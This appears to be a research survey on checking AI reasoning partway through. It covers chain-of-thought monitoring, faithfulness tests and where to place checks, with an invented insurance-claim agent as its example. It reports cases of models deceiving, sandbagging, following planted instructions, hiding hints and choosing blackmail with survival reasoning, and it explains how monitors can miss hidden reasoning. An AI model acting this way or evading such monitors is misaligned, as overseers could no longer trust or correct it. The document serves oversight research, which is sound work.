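# Checking a model's reasoning at intermediate steps: where to place checks, how often, and what they show

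## What an intermediate check is and what it can show

An intermediate check is a test that a person or program runs on a language model's work before the model finishes it. Models that solve hard problems usually write out their reasoning first, so an observer can examine it while mistakes are still easy to undo. Companies already run such checks on a large scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors the reasoning and actions of the company's flagship model in all its internal work with tools, and pages a person who can stop the work.

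### How a reasoning model and an agent work

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes how the model computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, samples one, and repeats the process with that token added. A reasoning model generates text the same way, but its developers have trained it to write at length before it answers, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. The text it writes before its answer or next action is its chain of thought.

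In this kind of training, the reward usually depends on the final answer, and nobody grades the chain of thought directly. Some forty researchers from competing companies and from institutes conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that the chain of thought can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Finding such things is much of the reason for reading the chain of thought.

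A model becomes an agent when the surrounding software lets it use tools over many steps. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a structured request, for example to open a file, run a program or send a payment. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues reasoning from there. The reasoning trace is the stored record of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

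Whoever runs the check may see less than the full trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank the evidence available to an observer by its distance from the computation: the network's internal numerical states, the raw trace, a summary the provider releases in place of the trace, and the explanation shown to the user. A summary can omit the hedging and changes of mind that a checker needs to judge confidence, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

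To check reasoning partway through, a designer divides the trace into steps. A step is the smallest part that gets its own verdict, such as one inference or one tool call. A checkpoint is a point in the reasoning where a check runs before the work continues or anyone relies on it. (Machine-learning engineers also use the word for a saved copy of a model's weights.) The checkpoint interval is the number of steps, or the time, between two checkpoints. The checker is the program, proof tool, other model or person that gives the verdict. It can make two kinds of error, a miss when it accepts a bad step and a false alarm when it rejects a good one. Developers can also use verdicts on steps in training, which is called process supervision.

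### An invented insurance claim

The following case and its figures are invented. An insurer lets an agent settle small household claims. A policyholder reports that a burst pipe has ruined a floor and some furniture. The floor costs €6,200 to repair and the furniture was worth €2,400, but the policy pays at most €2,000 for furniture, and the policyholder pays the first €500 of any loss (the excess). The insurer has given the agent two standing rules: it may not pay more than €10,000 without a person's approval, and it may pay only into the bank account on the policy file. The agent settles the claim in 16 steps.

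| Step | What the agent does | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the claim form | Tool call |
| 2 | Opens the policy | Tool call |
| 3 | Opens the plumber's report and the invoices | Tool call |
| 4 | Notes the date of the damage (14 April) and of the claim (20 April) | Inference |
| 5 | Finds that the damage falls within the policy period | Inference |
| 6 | Finds that the claim came within the 30 days allowed | Inference |
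| 7 | Identifies the cause as a burst pipe | Inference |
| 8 | Finds that the policy covers burst pipes | Inference |
| 9 | Finds that no exclusion applies | Inference |
| 10 | Takes the cost of the floor from the invoice: €6,200 | Inference |
| 11 | Reduces the furniture from €2,400 to the limit of €2,000 | Inference |
| 12 | Adds the two: €8,200 | Inference |
| 13 | Subtracts the excess: €7,700 | Inference |
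| 14 | Decides to accept the claim for €7,700 | Inference |
| 15 | Prepares a payment order to the account on file | Tool call |
| 16 | Sends the payment | Tool call, irreversible |

Up to step 15, the insurer can discard its work and start again, repeating only a little computing. The money is gone after step 16, so a later check can only show that the insurer should not have paid it.

### Four questions a check may answer

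An intermediate check can test whether a step is correct. At step 13, a program can do this by repeating the subtraction. Step 9 is harder to check because somebody has to interpret the policy's wording.

*Does the step respect a stated constraint?* At step 15, comparing two account numbers answers this. Whether a step respects a constraint is independent of whether its result is correct. If the agent subtracts the excess twice, it gets €7,200, which is wrong but breaks neither of the insurer's rules. If it correctly calculates €7,700 but sends the money to an account named in a later e-mail, it breaks one of them.

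*Does the trace show misconduct?* Suppose the plumber's report gives no cause, but the model writes in its chain of thought before step 7 that entering "burst pipe" will let the case close. If it makes that entry at step 7, all the later steps follow correctly from a false entry. A checker that looks for misconduct, or for some other stated property of behaviour, is called a monitor. Models have often revealed such behaviour in their written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues quote the line "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" as typical of a model that has fallen for instructions planted by an attacker. Actions alone can be ambiguous. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does badly on a safety test, where an observer who sees only the actions can hardly tell deliberate underperformance from lack of ability.

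A person may later need to reconstruct why the agent decided as it did. When the policyholder complains about the furniture eight months later, an auditor has to find the limit that the agent applied at step 11 and needs some reason to believe that this limit changed the figure.

A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another even when the checker has all the relevant documents. Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, to look for security flaws in short programs. One program reserved 2*n* + 1 bytes of memory to hold two copies of a text of length *n* and the null character that marks its end. The model claimed that null characters inside the text would make the length function count too little, so that copying would overrun the reserved space. This explanation is easy to follow and makes clear why the model reached its verdict, but it is wrong, because the copying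 functions stop at the same null character as the length function. Three OpenAI models, acting as a jury with access to the program, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, all accepted the analysis. A human audit and an independent expert both rejected it. Across the three models whose work it judged, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses "incorrect", and it used "partially correct" more than twice as often as the human reviewers did.

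### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how easily a person can follow the reasoning and judge it. The rubric in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) counts even confused reasoning that runs down a wrong path as legible if a typical reader can follow it. The rubric separately scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. A chain of thought in a language the reader does not know could score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. Neither score measures whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer.

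Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the decision. Rereading the text cannot establish it, because that computation happens outside the text. Li and colleagues count a step as faithful only if the network's internal states encode its content and that encoding contributes causally to the output. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write reasons for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words are little more than filler. Or it may hide working content in the choice and order of ordinary-looking words, which is called steganography. If the insurance agent accepted the claim because the policyholder's letter was angry, and then wrote steps 5 to 9 to justify that,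 those steps could all be true and the trace would still be unfaithful. Only an experiment, such as changing the letter and running the agent again, could reveal this.

Monitorability is how accurately a given monitor can identify a stated property of a model's behaviour from the material it is shown. It depends on the monitor, the property and the material, so a trace has no single monitorability. Monitorability can be good even when the trace's faithfulness is unknown. In a second study, Li and colleagues gave models factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that had not, while seven analyses of the network's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. But the monitor's success is little evidence that the written reasoning was useful, because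 a simple rule that used only the final answers did equally well.

Davies and Bearman arrange these properties as a sequence of conditions. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, then be readable, then faithful. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must add something to watching the actions. This seems right as an account of chain-of-thought monitoring at its best, but many checks don't need all of these conditions. A check can often test correctness and stated constraints without assuming faithfulness. For example, a reviewer can look up whether the account number at step 15 is on file without knowing what happened inside the network. A search for misconduct needs the incriminating part of the reasoning to appear in the text, and an auditor who wants to know why the agent made a decision depends almost entirely on faithfulness.

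### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect models to write out at least some of their reasoning, based on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and the computation runs through it once, from bottom to top, to produce each token. Each layer can use what the network computed at the level below for earlier tokens, but nothing computed near the top can return to lower layers except through the written token, which becomes input to the next run. A chain of dependent operations too long for one pass must therefore go through a token somewhere, and the chain of thought serves as the model's working memory.

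Korbak and colleagues add that models tend to use this working memory much as people use language, because they learn first from human writing. They combine the two points into what they call the externalized reasoning property, which holds that for sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought, and that by default people can understand it.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest sequence of simple operations, each dependent on the one before, that a model can perform between two points a person can interpret. In an ordinary transformer, those points are the tokens. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, this depth is at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. The bound is 11,662 at the model's maximum length, and doubling the text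 raises it by only 20 operations. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from token to token, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. These figures are upper bounds on what a design permits, and a given model may use much less.

A model can do a good deal of thinking in some eleven thousand consecutive operations, so it doesn't need to write out short computations. Comparing a date with a policy period, or taking 500 from 8,200, surely fits into a single pass, and the same may be true of each of the insurance agent's inferences. If so, the architecture doesn't force the agent to write down its real reason for accepting the claim. Whether it does then depends on its habit of writing out reasoning even when the task doesn't require it, which Korbak and colleagues call the propensity to think out loud. They warn that when a task doesn't require written reasoning,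 a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety, and they leave open whether the gravest harms need long reasoning at all.

Models can also do a growing range of work without writing out their reasoning. When OpenAI prevented GPT-6 Astra from reasoning in writing, it could still do far more tasks than its predecessors. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have risen about tenfold. With reasoning switched on, Astra writes shorter chains of thought than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. OpenAI reports that monitorability fell substantially, but much less when the chains are long.

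Text that the model needs also doesn't have to be readable to people. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could give its tokens private meanings, and that the visible reasoning might be only the innocent part. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI, in a report on one incident, printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from its agents' reasoning, presumably because the originals were hard to follow. However, OpenAI tested Astra and found no sign that it can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the argument seems to hold so far for long reasoning in that model.

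What an intermediate check can show depends on the model's architecture. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) uses the term latent reasoning for complex reasoning that never appears in the chain of thought, and asks companies to publish externally verified figures for opaque serial depth. A week earlier, Kahn (2026) had reported on worries about Astra's design in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. According to press accounts, Astra is a "looped" transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports the company's reply that Astra's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer, and that the model writes out its reasoning less often, though not by design. The researcher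 Sebastian Raschka regards looping as a tiny change that need not obscure anything. On Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure, a fixed number of loops is like adding layers, so running the same layers twice would roughly double their share of the hidden depth. That is a real loss for anyone who relies on the text, but much smaller than the loss from a recurrent design, where the hidden depth keeps growing as the text gets longer.

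## Dividing the reasoning into checkable steps and placing the checks

The insurance agent's trace was already divided into 16 steps, but a real chain of thought is continuous text in which the model guesses, changes its mind and repeats itself. The designer has to decide where each step ends, how to find out what the model is claiming at that point, and which of these points to check.

### Where a check can go

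| Boundary | What the checker sees | What it misses | What it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a sentence | One statement, moments after the model writes it | Errors that appear only when several sentences stand together | Almost nothing if it runs alongside the model, otherwise every sentence |
| End of an inference | A conclusion and the premises given for it | Premises left out, and a bad plan made of sound inferences | The next inference, if each must pass first |
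| Tool call | The exact tool and the values passed to it | The reason for the call, unless the checker also gets the reasoning | That call |
| End of a turn | All the work since the user's last message | Nothing in the trace, but the turn's tool calls have already taken effect | The reply to the user |
| Summary of earlier work | The summary and the text it replaces | Errors that both contain | The rest of the task |
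| Before an irreversible action | The action and everything that led to it | Nothing in the trace, but an early error has already wasted the work after it | The action |

Software can easily split a model's reasoning into sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) also prefer sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. On hard mathematics problems, the model they studied wrote an average of 144 sentences per answer. An inference is closer to what a checker needs, but it may take up half a sentence or span five sentences, so a person or program has to locate it first.

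When a task involves more text than a model can take in at once, the agent's software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. This is an easily overlooked place for a check. Suppose the insurance agent's summary kept the furniture's value of €2,400 but dropped the policy's limit of €2,000. Every later step could follow correctly from the summary, and the payment would still be wrong. A checker that compares the summary with the full text can catch the omission before the agent builds on it.

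The software can detect tool calls, ends of turns, summaries and irreversible actions without interpreting any prose. A check can start whenever one of these occurs, no matter how much the model has written since the last check.

### Asking a copy of the run where it stands

Free-form reasoning contains many statements that are only hypothetical or that the model later corrects. The insurance agent might write "if the pipe had simply worn out, the policy wouldn't pay", or reach a total of €8,600 and correct it a line later. A checker that treated either as a final claim would raise a false alarm.

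Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, deal with this by asking the model itself what it currently holds. Their system works as follows.

1. Before any run, a frontier model reads the written policy for the task and writes a small program for each rule. It also lists which program applies to which event.
2. During the run, the software looks for simple markers such as blank lines, phrases like "But wait", or tool calls. In the puzzle experiments it acted at every fortieth blank line.
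3. At a marker, it copies the text so far into a second run of the same model, called a fork, and asks the fork for the current state. In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 out of four numbers, the fork has to complete the sentence "The expression that I found till now is".
4. The programs test that state while the main run keeps writing. Each returns "satisfied", "violated" or, if the trace doesn't yet contain enough information, "unknown".
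5. If a rule is violated, the software stops the main run, discards everything after the fork point, adds feedback and lets the model continue. After five corrections it gives up and returns "No solution".

The fork has the whole trace, including the retractions, so it can report the hypothesis that has not been retracted. Its reply never enters the main run. The weakness is that the programs test what the fork reports, and the main run may go on to use something else. Tool calls need no fork, because a program can read their contents directly. The main run waits only before a call that changes something outside the model, such as a refund, so that the software can block the call.

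Extraction errors were rare in these tests. Of about 12,000 maze states, 5 were wrong and 15 were missing, and Bhat and colleagues found no errors in 14,587 tool calls. Checking should not slow down a run without violations, but they did not report measured times because their experiments shared servers.

The clearest evidence for checking midway comes from a comparison with running the same checking programs only on the finished answer. Both versions used Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and allowed up to four attempts. The model got 97.9% of maze questions right with midway checks and 88.8% with final checks. On the largest logic-grid puzzles it got 99.5% and 97.4%, and on the Game of 24 the two versions scored the same. A maze answer is a single letter, which gives a final check little to test. With final checks only, the model used about as many tokens on mazes as it did in an unchecked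 run, which suggests that the final check almost never rejected anything. Midway checks seem to help most with answers of this kind, such as "pay €7,700". Runs with midway checks used a third more tokens than unchecked runs on mazes, but about a third fewer on the Game of 24, where the software could stop the model once it had a correct expression.

Bhat and colleagues' headline result needs more caution. Qwen3-30B's score on 114 customer-service tasks from the telecom part of the benchmark τ²-bench rose from 32% to 88%, but programs written from the rulebook alone raised it only to 42%. Bhat and colleagues then examined traces from ten training tasks and added requirements that the benchmark enforces but the rulebook omits or misstates, which brought the score to 71%. For example, the rulebook allowed at most 2 GB of extra data, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. The rest of the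 gain came from a small model that listed the tool calls each request needed, so that a program could confirm the agent had made them.

When the rules were vague, the programs blocked too much. On AgentSafetyBench, whose rules include not calling tools before obtaining the necessary information, the strictest version raised the safety score from 49% to 72%. But helpfulness on tasks the agent could have completed safely fell from 98% to 89%. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.4, gained less than three points on a set of travel-booking tasks.

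Bhat and colleagues also work out when imperfect checks still help. They treat a run as either compliant or non-compliant at each step. Without checks, let δ be the chance that a compliant run breaks a rule at the next step, and γ the chance that a non-compliant run recovers unaided. Over many steps, the run is compliant for a share γ/(γ + δ) of them. With checks, let *a* be the chance that a compliant run stays compliant and *b* the chance that a non-compliant one recovers. The share becomes *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*), which is at least as high as before exactly when *b*/(1 − *a*) ≥ γ/δ. Missed violations only pull *b* back towards γ, so they waste the check but don't push compliance below its unchecked level. False alarms can lower *a* if feedback on a good step leads the model to break a rule. For two telecom rules, Bhat and colleagues estimated δ at 0.45 and γ at 0, so an unchecked run that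 broke either rule never recovered. With checks, compliance with those rules rose from 62% to 100%, but two rules are too few to validate the two-state model.

### Checking one step at a time against evidence

A designer can avoid extraction by making the model write in checkable pieces. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) does this for questions whose answers require combining facts from several of ten supplied passages. The model must write one atomic step at a time, which either takes one fact from one passage, performs one logical operation on earlier steps, or gives the final answer. Each step must correspond to a triple of two entities and a relation, such as "Lake Eden – located in – Alberta".

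The model then pauses while a separate checker reads the question, the passages and the steps so far. The checker is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 11,500 examples of good and bad steps. It returns a verdict, a diagnosis and guidance on what to write next. One question asked whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The answering model placed Lake Eden in New York because one passage mentioned a settlement there called Eden. It approved this step when asked to check its own work, but the separate checker pointed to the passage that places the lake in Canada.

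Across 3,000 questions and five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 76.7% without checks to 85.6% with them. When the models checked their own steps, accuracy was 75.2%, slightly lower than with no checks. On much smaller samples, two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, each gained about three percentage points. The test questions were somewhat favourable, since Kwon and colleagues had removed the 3% to 14% of questions in each validation set for which their software found no chain of evidence.

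It is unclear how much of this gain comes from catching errors. With Llama 3.1 8B, the diagnosis alone gave 77.9% and the guidance alone gave 85.4%, as much as both together. The five models started between 67% and 81% and all finished between 84% and 86%. The checker therefore seems to have done part of the reasoning by telling the other model where to look next. Also, 64% of the steps it flagged were procedural errors such as repetition or wandering off topic, and a repeated step may still be true.

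The first three steps contained 59% of the detected errors, which favours early checks when later steps build on earlier ones. Detecting an error didn't guarantee that the model would fix it, since some models repeated the mistake even after receiving an accurate diagnosis and explicit guidance.

### Checking equations as the model writes them

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) checks only the equations in a model's text, which are already formal, without restricting the model's format or calling a second model. As the text arrives, a program picks out each completed equation and splits a chain such as *a* = *b* = *c* into pairs. It skips definitions and trivial claims, as well as equations with different symbols on their two sides, which usually state a condition to solve. For the rest, it substitutes sample numbers and compares the two sides. A clear disagreement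 reveals an error, though agreement doesn't prove that the equation is correct.

A check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor while the model continues on its graphics chips. If the two sides don't match, the software keeps the faulty step but discards whatever the model wrote after it. It then adds a sentence in the model's voice that begins with "Wait", gives the two conflicting values, and proposes to redo the line. The software can do this at most three times per question.

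Elimelech and colleagues tested 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, five times each. With checking, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. Answers became 6% to 7% longer. The program discarded only 1 to 16 tokens per answer on average, so nearly all the extra length came from the models reworking their mistakes. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers in which the program found an error and barely changed among the others, which is good evidence that the corrections caused the improvement. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems it had solved in one, two or three of four unchecked attempts, so the corrections mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

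The program found an error in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It can't detect a misread question, a poor strategy, an error stated in prose or a correct calculation from a false premise. In the insurance claim, an agent that didn't apply the furniture limit would write 6,200 + 2,400 = 8,600 and 8,600 − 500 = 8,100. Both equations are correct, but the insurer would overpay by €400. The two Qwen models were also versions without a separate reasoning phase, so the results provide little evidence about equations in long exploratory reasoning, where a model may write a false equation to refute it.

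### Finding the steps that influence the answer

All three methods check whatever they can, whether or not it matters to the result. Bogdan and colleagues measure how much a sentence matters by resampling. They cut the trace just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. Since the model often writes much the same sentence again, they count only continuations in which the replacement has a different meaning. For a sentence *S* and its replacement *T*, the importance is

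*D*<sub>KL</sub>[*p*(*A*′ | *T* ≉ *S*) ‖ *p*(*A*)]

Here *A* is the answer with *S* kept, *A*′ is the answer without *S*, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ten mathematics problems. Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model went back on an earlier conclusion, influenced the answer more than calculations did. Calculations rank highest under an older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. They explain the difference by noting that a plan may already have determined which calculation follows. That favours checking the choice of method early, even though calculations are easier to check. However, 20 traces from one model in one subject are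 weak evidence for a general rule.

A weakness of resampling is that the model may restore the removed idea several sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct for this by resampling until the idea stays out of the whole trace, counting the attempts this takes, and measuring importance only on traces free of the idea. The paper tests four models in a staged scenario where they can blackmail a man over an affair. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that formed the plan had a larger effect. A check meant to prevent blackmail therefore belongs where the plan forms, though a monitor may still usefully flag talk of survival, because a sentence can signal misconduct without causing it.

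Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning had almost no effect. Sentences of similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had a much larger effect, and some eliminated the blackmail altogether. Correcting a model by inserting text may therefore fail. In Bhat and colleagues' maze experiments, however, the first feedback message raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.40 to 0.88. This feedback probably worked better than general expressions of doubt because it identified a specific mistake that the model could confirm and act on.

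Some influences on a model's answer are spread across many steps of its reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and put longer and longer portions of each into a prompt that didn't contain the hint. The rate of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the portions got longer. Each step in such a trace can look acceptable by itself, so a check on any single step will probably pass.

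Resampling takes too much computation for live use. At 100 continuations per sentence, an average trace from the mathematics study would need about 14,400 continuations. An organisation can instead run it on a sample of finished cases to learn which kinds of step most affect the decision, then place its live checks at those steps.

### Training models to state checkable claims

Elimelech and colleagues propose training models to state intermediate claims that a program can check with little compute, even where the model doesn't need those claims to reach its answer. They haven't tested the idea, which they compare to chip design, where engineers add circuits whose only purpose is to make faults easy to find.

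Their results partly support this. Accuracy improved only where the program found an error, so more checkable claims should lead to more corrections. For Qwen3-4B, about three quarters of the answers were wrong, but the program flagged only about a fifth of all answers, so most wrong answers went unflagged. However, only 21% to 51% of the wrong answers with a detected error ended up correct, so wider coverage would still leave many answers wrong.

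The larger doubt is which claims a trained model would state. If training rewards claims that pass the check, a model can earn the reward by stating trivial claims and leaving the doubtful steps in prose. The share of checked claims would then rise while the checks covered less of the reasoning that decides the answer. A fair test would train one copy of a model to state claims, leave another unchanged, and use resampling to measure whether the stated claims influence the answer. It would also compare the two copies with the checker off to measure how much the extra writing reduces accuracy.

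Much of the benefit is available without training. The agent's software can require the agent to enter a few values in fixed fields at chosen moments, as it already does for every tool call. The values are then easy to compare with the documents, though entering them doesn't show that the agent used them in its decision.

### Placing the checks in the insurance claim

The insurer can cover the 16 steps with five checks. At each of the first four checks, the agent fills in a short form with its finding and the document it relied on.

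| After step | What the check does | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A program recalculates the policy period and the 30-day deadline from the claim form and the policy | No |
| 7 | A model compares the stated cause with the plumber's report and reads the reasoning that led to it | No |
| 9 | A model or a person goes through the policy's own list of covered causes and exclusions | No |
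| 13 | A program recalculates the payment from the invoices, the furniture limit and the excess | No |
| 15 | A program tests the finished payment order and collects the earlier verdicts | Yes |

The first three steps only open documents, and they don't need separate checks if every checker uses the policy number on the claim form to fetch its own copies. If the agent has opened the wrong policy, its dates will probably differ from the program's.

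Step 6 gets a check because it takes only two date subtractions, and a claim outside the period makes all the later work pointless. Step 7 gets one because steps 8 and 9 depend on it. The SAFE results suggest giving this check to a separate model, since models approved too many of their own mistakes. If the insurer also reads the reasoning, it may notice an agent that enters "burst pipe" just to close the case.

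After step 9, the danger is that the agent never considered an exclusion. A missed exclusion won't appear in the trace, so the checker has to go through the policy's list of exclusions and ask for a finding on each one. This is the slowest of the five checks, particularly if a person does it, but the agent can keep working in the meantime.

One recalculation after step 13 replaces separate checks on steps 10 to 13. It must take its figures from the documents, because the mistaken total of €8,100 passes any test of the agent's equations alone. Step 14 gets no live check because it adds no new fact. Resampling on a sample of closed claims can test whether something irrelevant, such as the tone of the policyholder's letter, influenced the decision.

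The agent waits only after step 15, because step 16 is the only one the insurer can't undo. The program confirms that the account matches the one on the policy file, and that the amount matches the recalculated €7,700 and doesn't exceed €10,000. It also requires a verdict from each earlier check. In interwhen, a missing value leads to "unknown" and the run continues, which is reasonable in the middle of a puzzle. Before a payment, an "unknown" should instead hold the money until a person has looked at the claim. The software must then send exactly the order that passed, because an agent that can edit the order after the check can send the money anywhere.

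## Testing whether the written reasoning reflects the decision

Rereading a trace can't establish whether it is faithful, so testers change something and run the model again. They may change the question and look for the effect in the reasoning, or change the reasoning and look for the effect in the answer. All such tests are indirect, because nobody has an independent record of the model's computation to compare with the text. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats all current measures of faithfulness as proxies and argues for using several at once.

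| Test | What the tester does | What counts against the reasoning | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Adds a hint that favours one answer | The answer moves to the hinted one and the model doesn't mention the hint | Whether the model used the hint as it describes, and whether it left out other influences |
| Truncation | Stops the reasoning early and makes the model answer | The model already gives its final answer | Whether the later text mattered for its meaning or only as room for computation |
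| Editing | Puts a mistake into one step and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same | Whether something outside the text also shaped the answer |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The model answers as well as it did with the reasoning | Whether the original wording carried hidden content |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning | The model answers worse | Whether the model decided first and reasoned afterwards |

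### A hint test with invented numbers

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether a colleague's opinion sways its agent at step 7, where the agent picks one of four causes: burst pipe, worn pipe, blocked drain or flood. It takes 1,000 closed claims and does the following.

1. It runs the agent on each claim and notes the cause the agent picks.
2. It chooses one of the other three causes at random and adds a line to the file, such as "A colleague thinks the cause was a blocked drain".
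3. It runs the agent again with this line. In 240 claims, the agent now picks the hinted cause.
4. A reviewer reads those 240 traces and finds 60 in which the agent gives the colleague's opinion as a reason. The raw disclosure rate is 60/240, or 25%.
5. It runs the agent once more without the line. In 40 claims, the agent picks the cause that the hint would have named, although it has seen no hint.

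The last run provides the correction for chance. A model samples its words, so its answer can change between two identical runs. About 40 of the 240 changes would have happened anyway, which leaves about 200 that the hint caused. In general, let *p*₁ be the rate of the hinted answer with the hint and *p*₀ the rate without it. The share of hinted answers that the hint influenced is then at least

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁

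which here is (0.24 − 0.04)/0.24, or 0.83. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use the same quantity, which epidemiologists call the excess fraction. Dividing the raw 25% by 0.83 gives a corrected disclosure rate of 30%.

That 30% is the most favourable estimate, because it assumes that all 60 disclosures fall among the 200 changes the hint caused and that the hint played no part in the other 40. The insurer can conclude that a colleague's opinion changed the recorded cause in roughly 140 claims or more without appearing as a reason. It can't identify those claims, because a single trace doesn't show whether the hint or chance caused the change. The insurer also learns nothing about influences it didn't test, such as the tone of the policyholder's letter.

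The reviewer's instructions also need to say that an agent has not disclosed the hint if it mentions the colleague's opinion only to reject it, or repeats it while listing the contents of the file. The margin of error for the raw rate depends on how many answers changed. With 240 changed answers, it is between five and six percentage points. If only 24 answers had changed and six agents' traces had disclosed the hint, the rate would still be 25%, but the margin would be about 17 points.

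### What hint tests have found

Turpin and colleagues popularized this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), where they arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. As the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, this refutes the simple causal picture that the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone shapes the answer.

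Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some hints gave a user's opinion, while others hid the answer in the question's metadata or in code for grading it. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so a long trace is not evidence of full disclosure.

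These rates vary widely between reasoning models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six types of hint, using 498 questions from the same two sources. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. They also depended on the type of hint, and were only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for those that appealed to a user's opinion. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

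The person or program that reads the traces can change the result considerably. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in the form of a user's opinion, agreement between methods fell as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A ten-point gap between two models tested in different studies therefore means little. The same model, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged 39% of hints in Chen and colleagues' test and 59% in one by Chua and Evans.

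Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He takes this to mean that the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in what they show the user. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, a checker that receives only the final answer will miss most of the evidence.

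Hint tests also stop working when the hints change too few of a model's answers. Anthropic reported this of Claude Opus 4, which used such hints much less than earlier Anthropic models did. Subtler influences may still affect a model in real work, so its resistance to obvious hints in a test is only weak reassurance.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) intervened on the reasoning itself in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains averaged four sentences.

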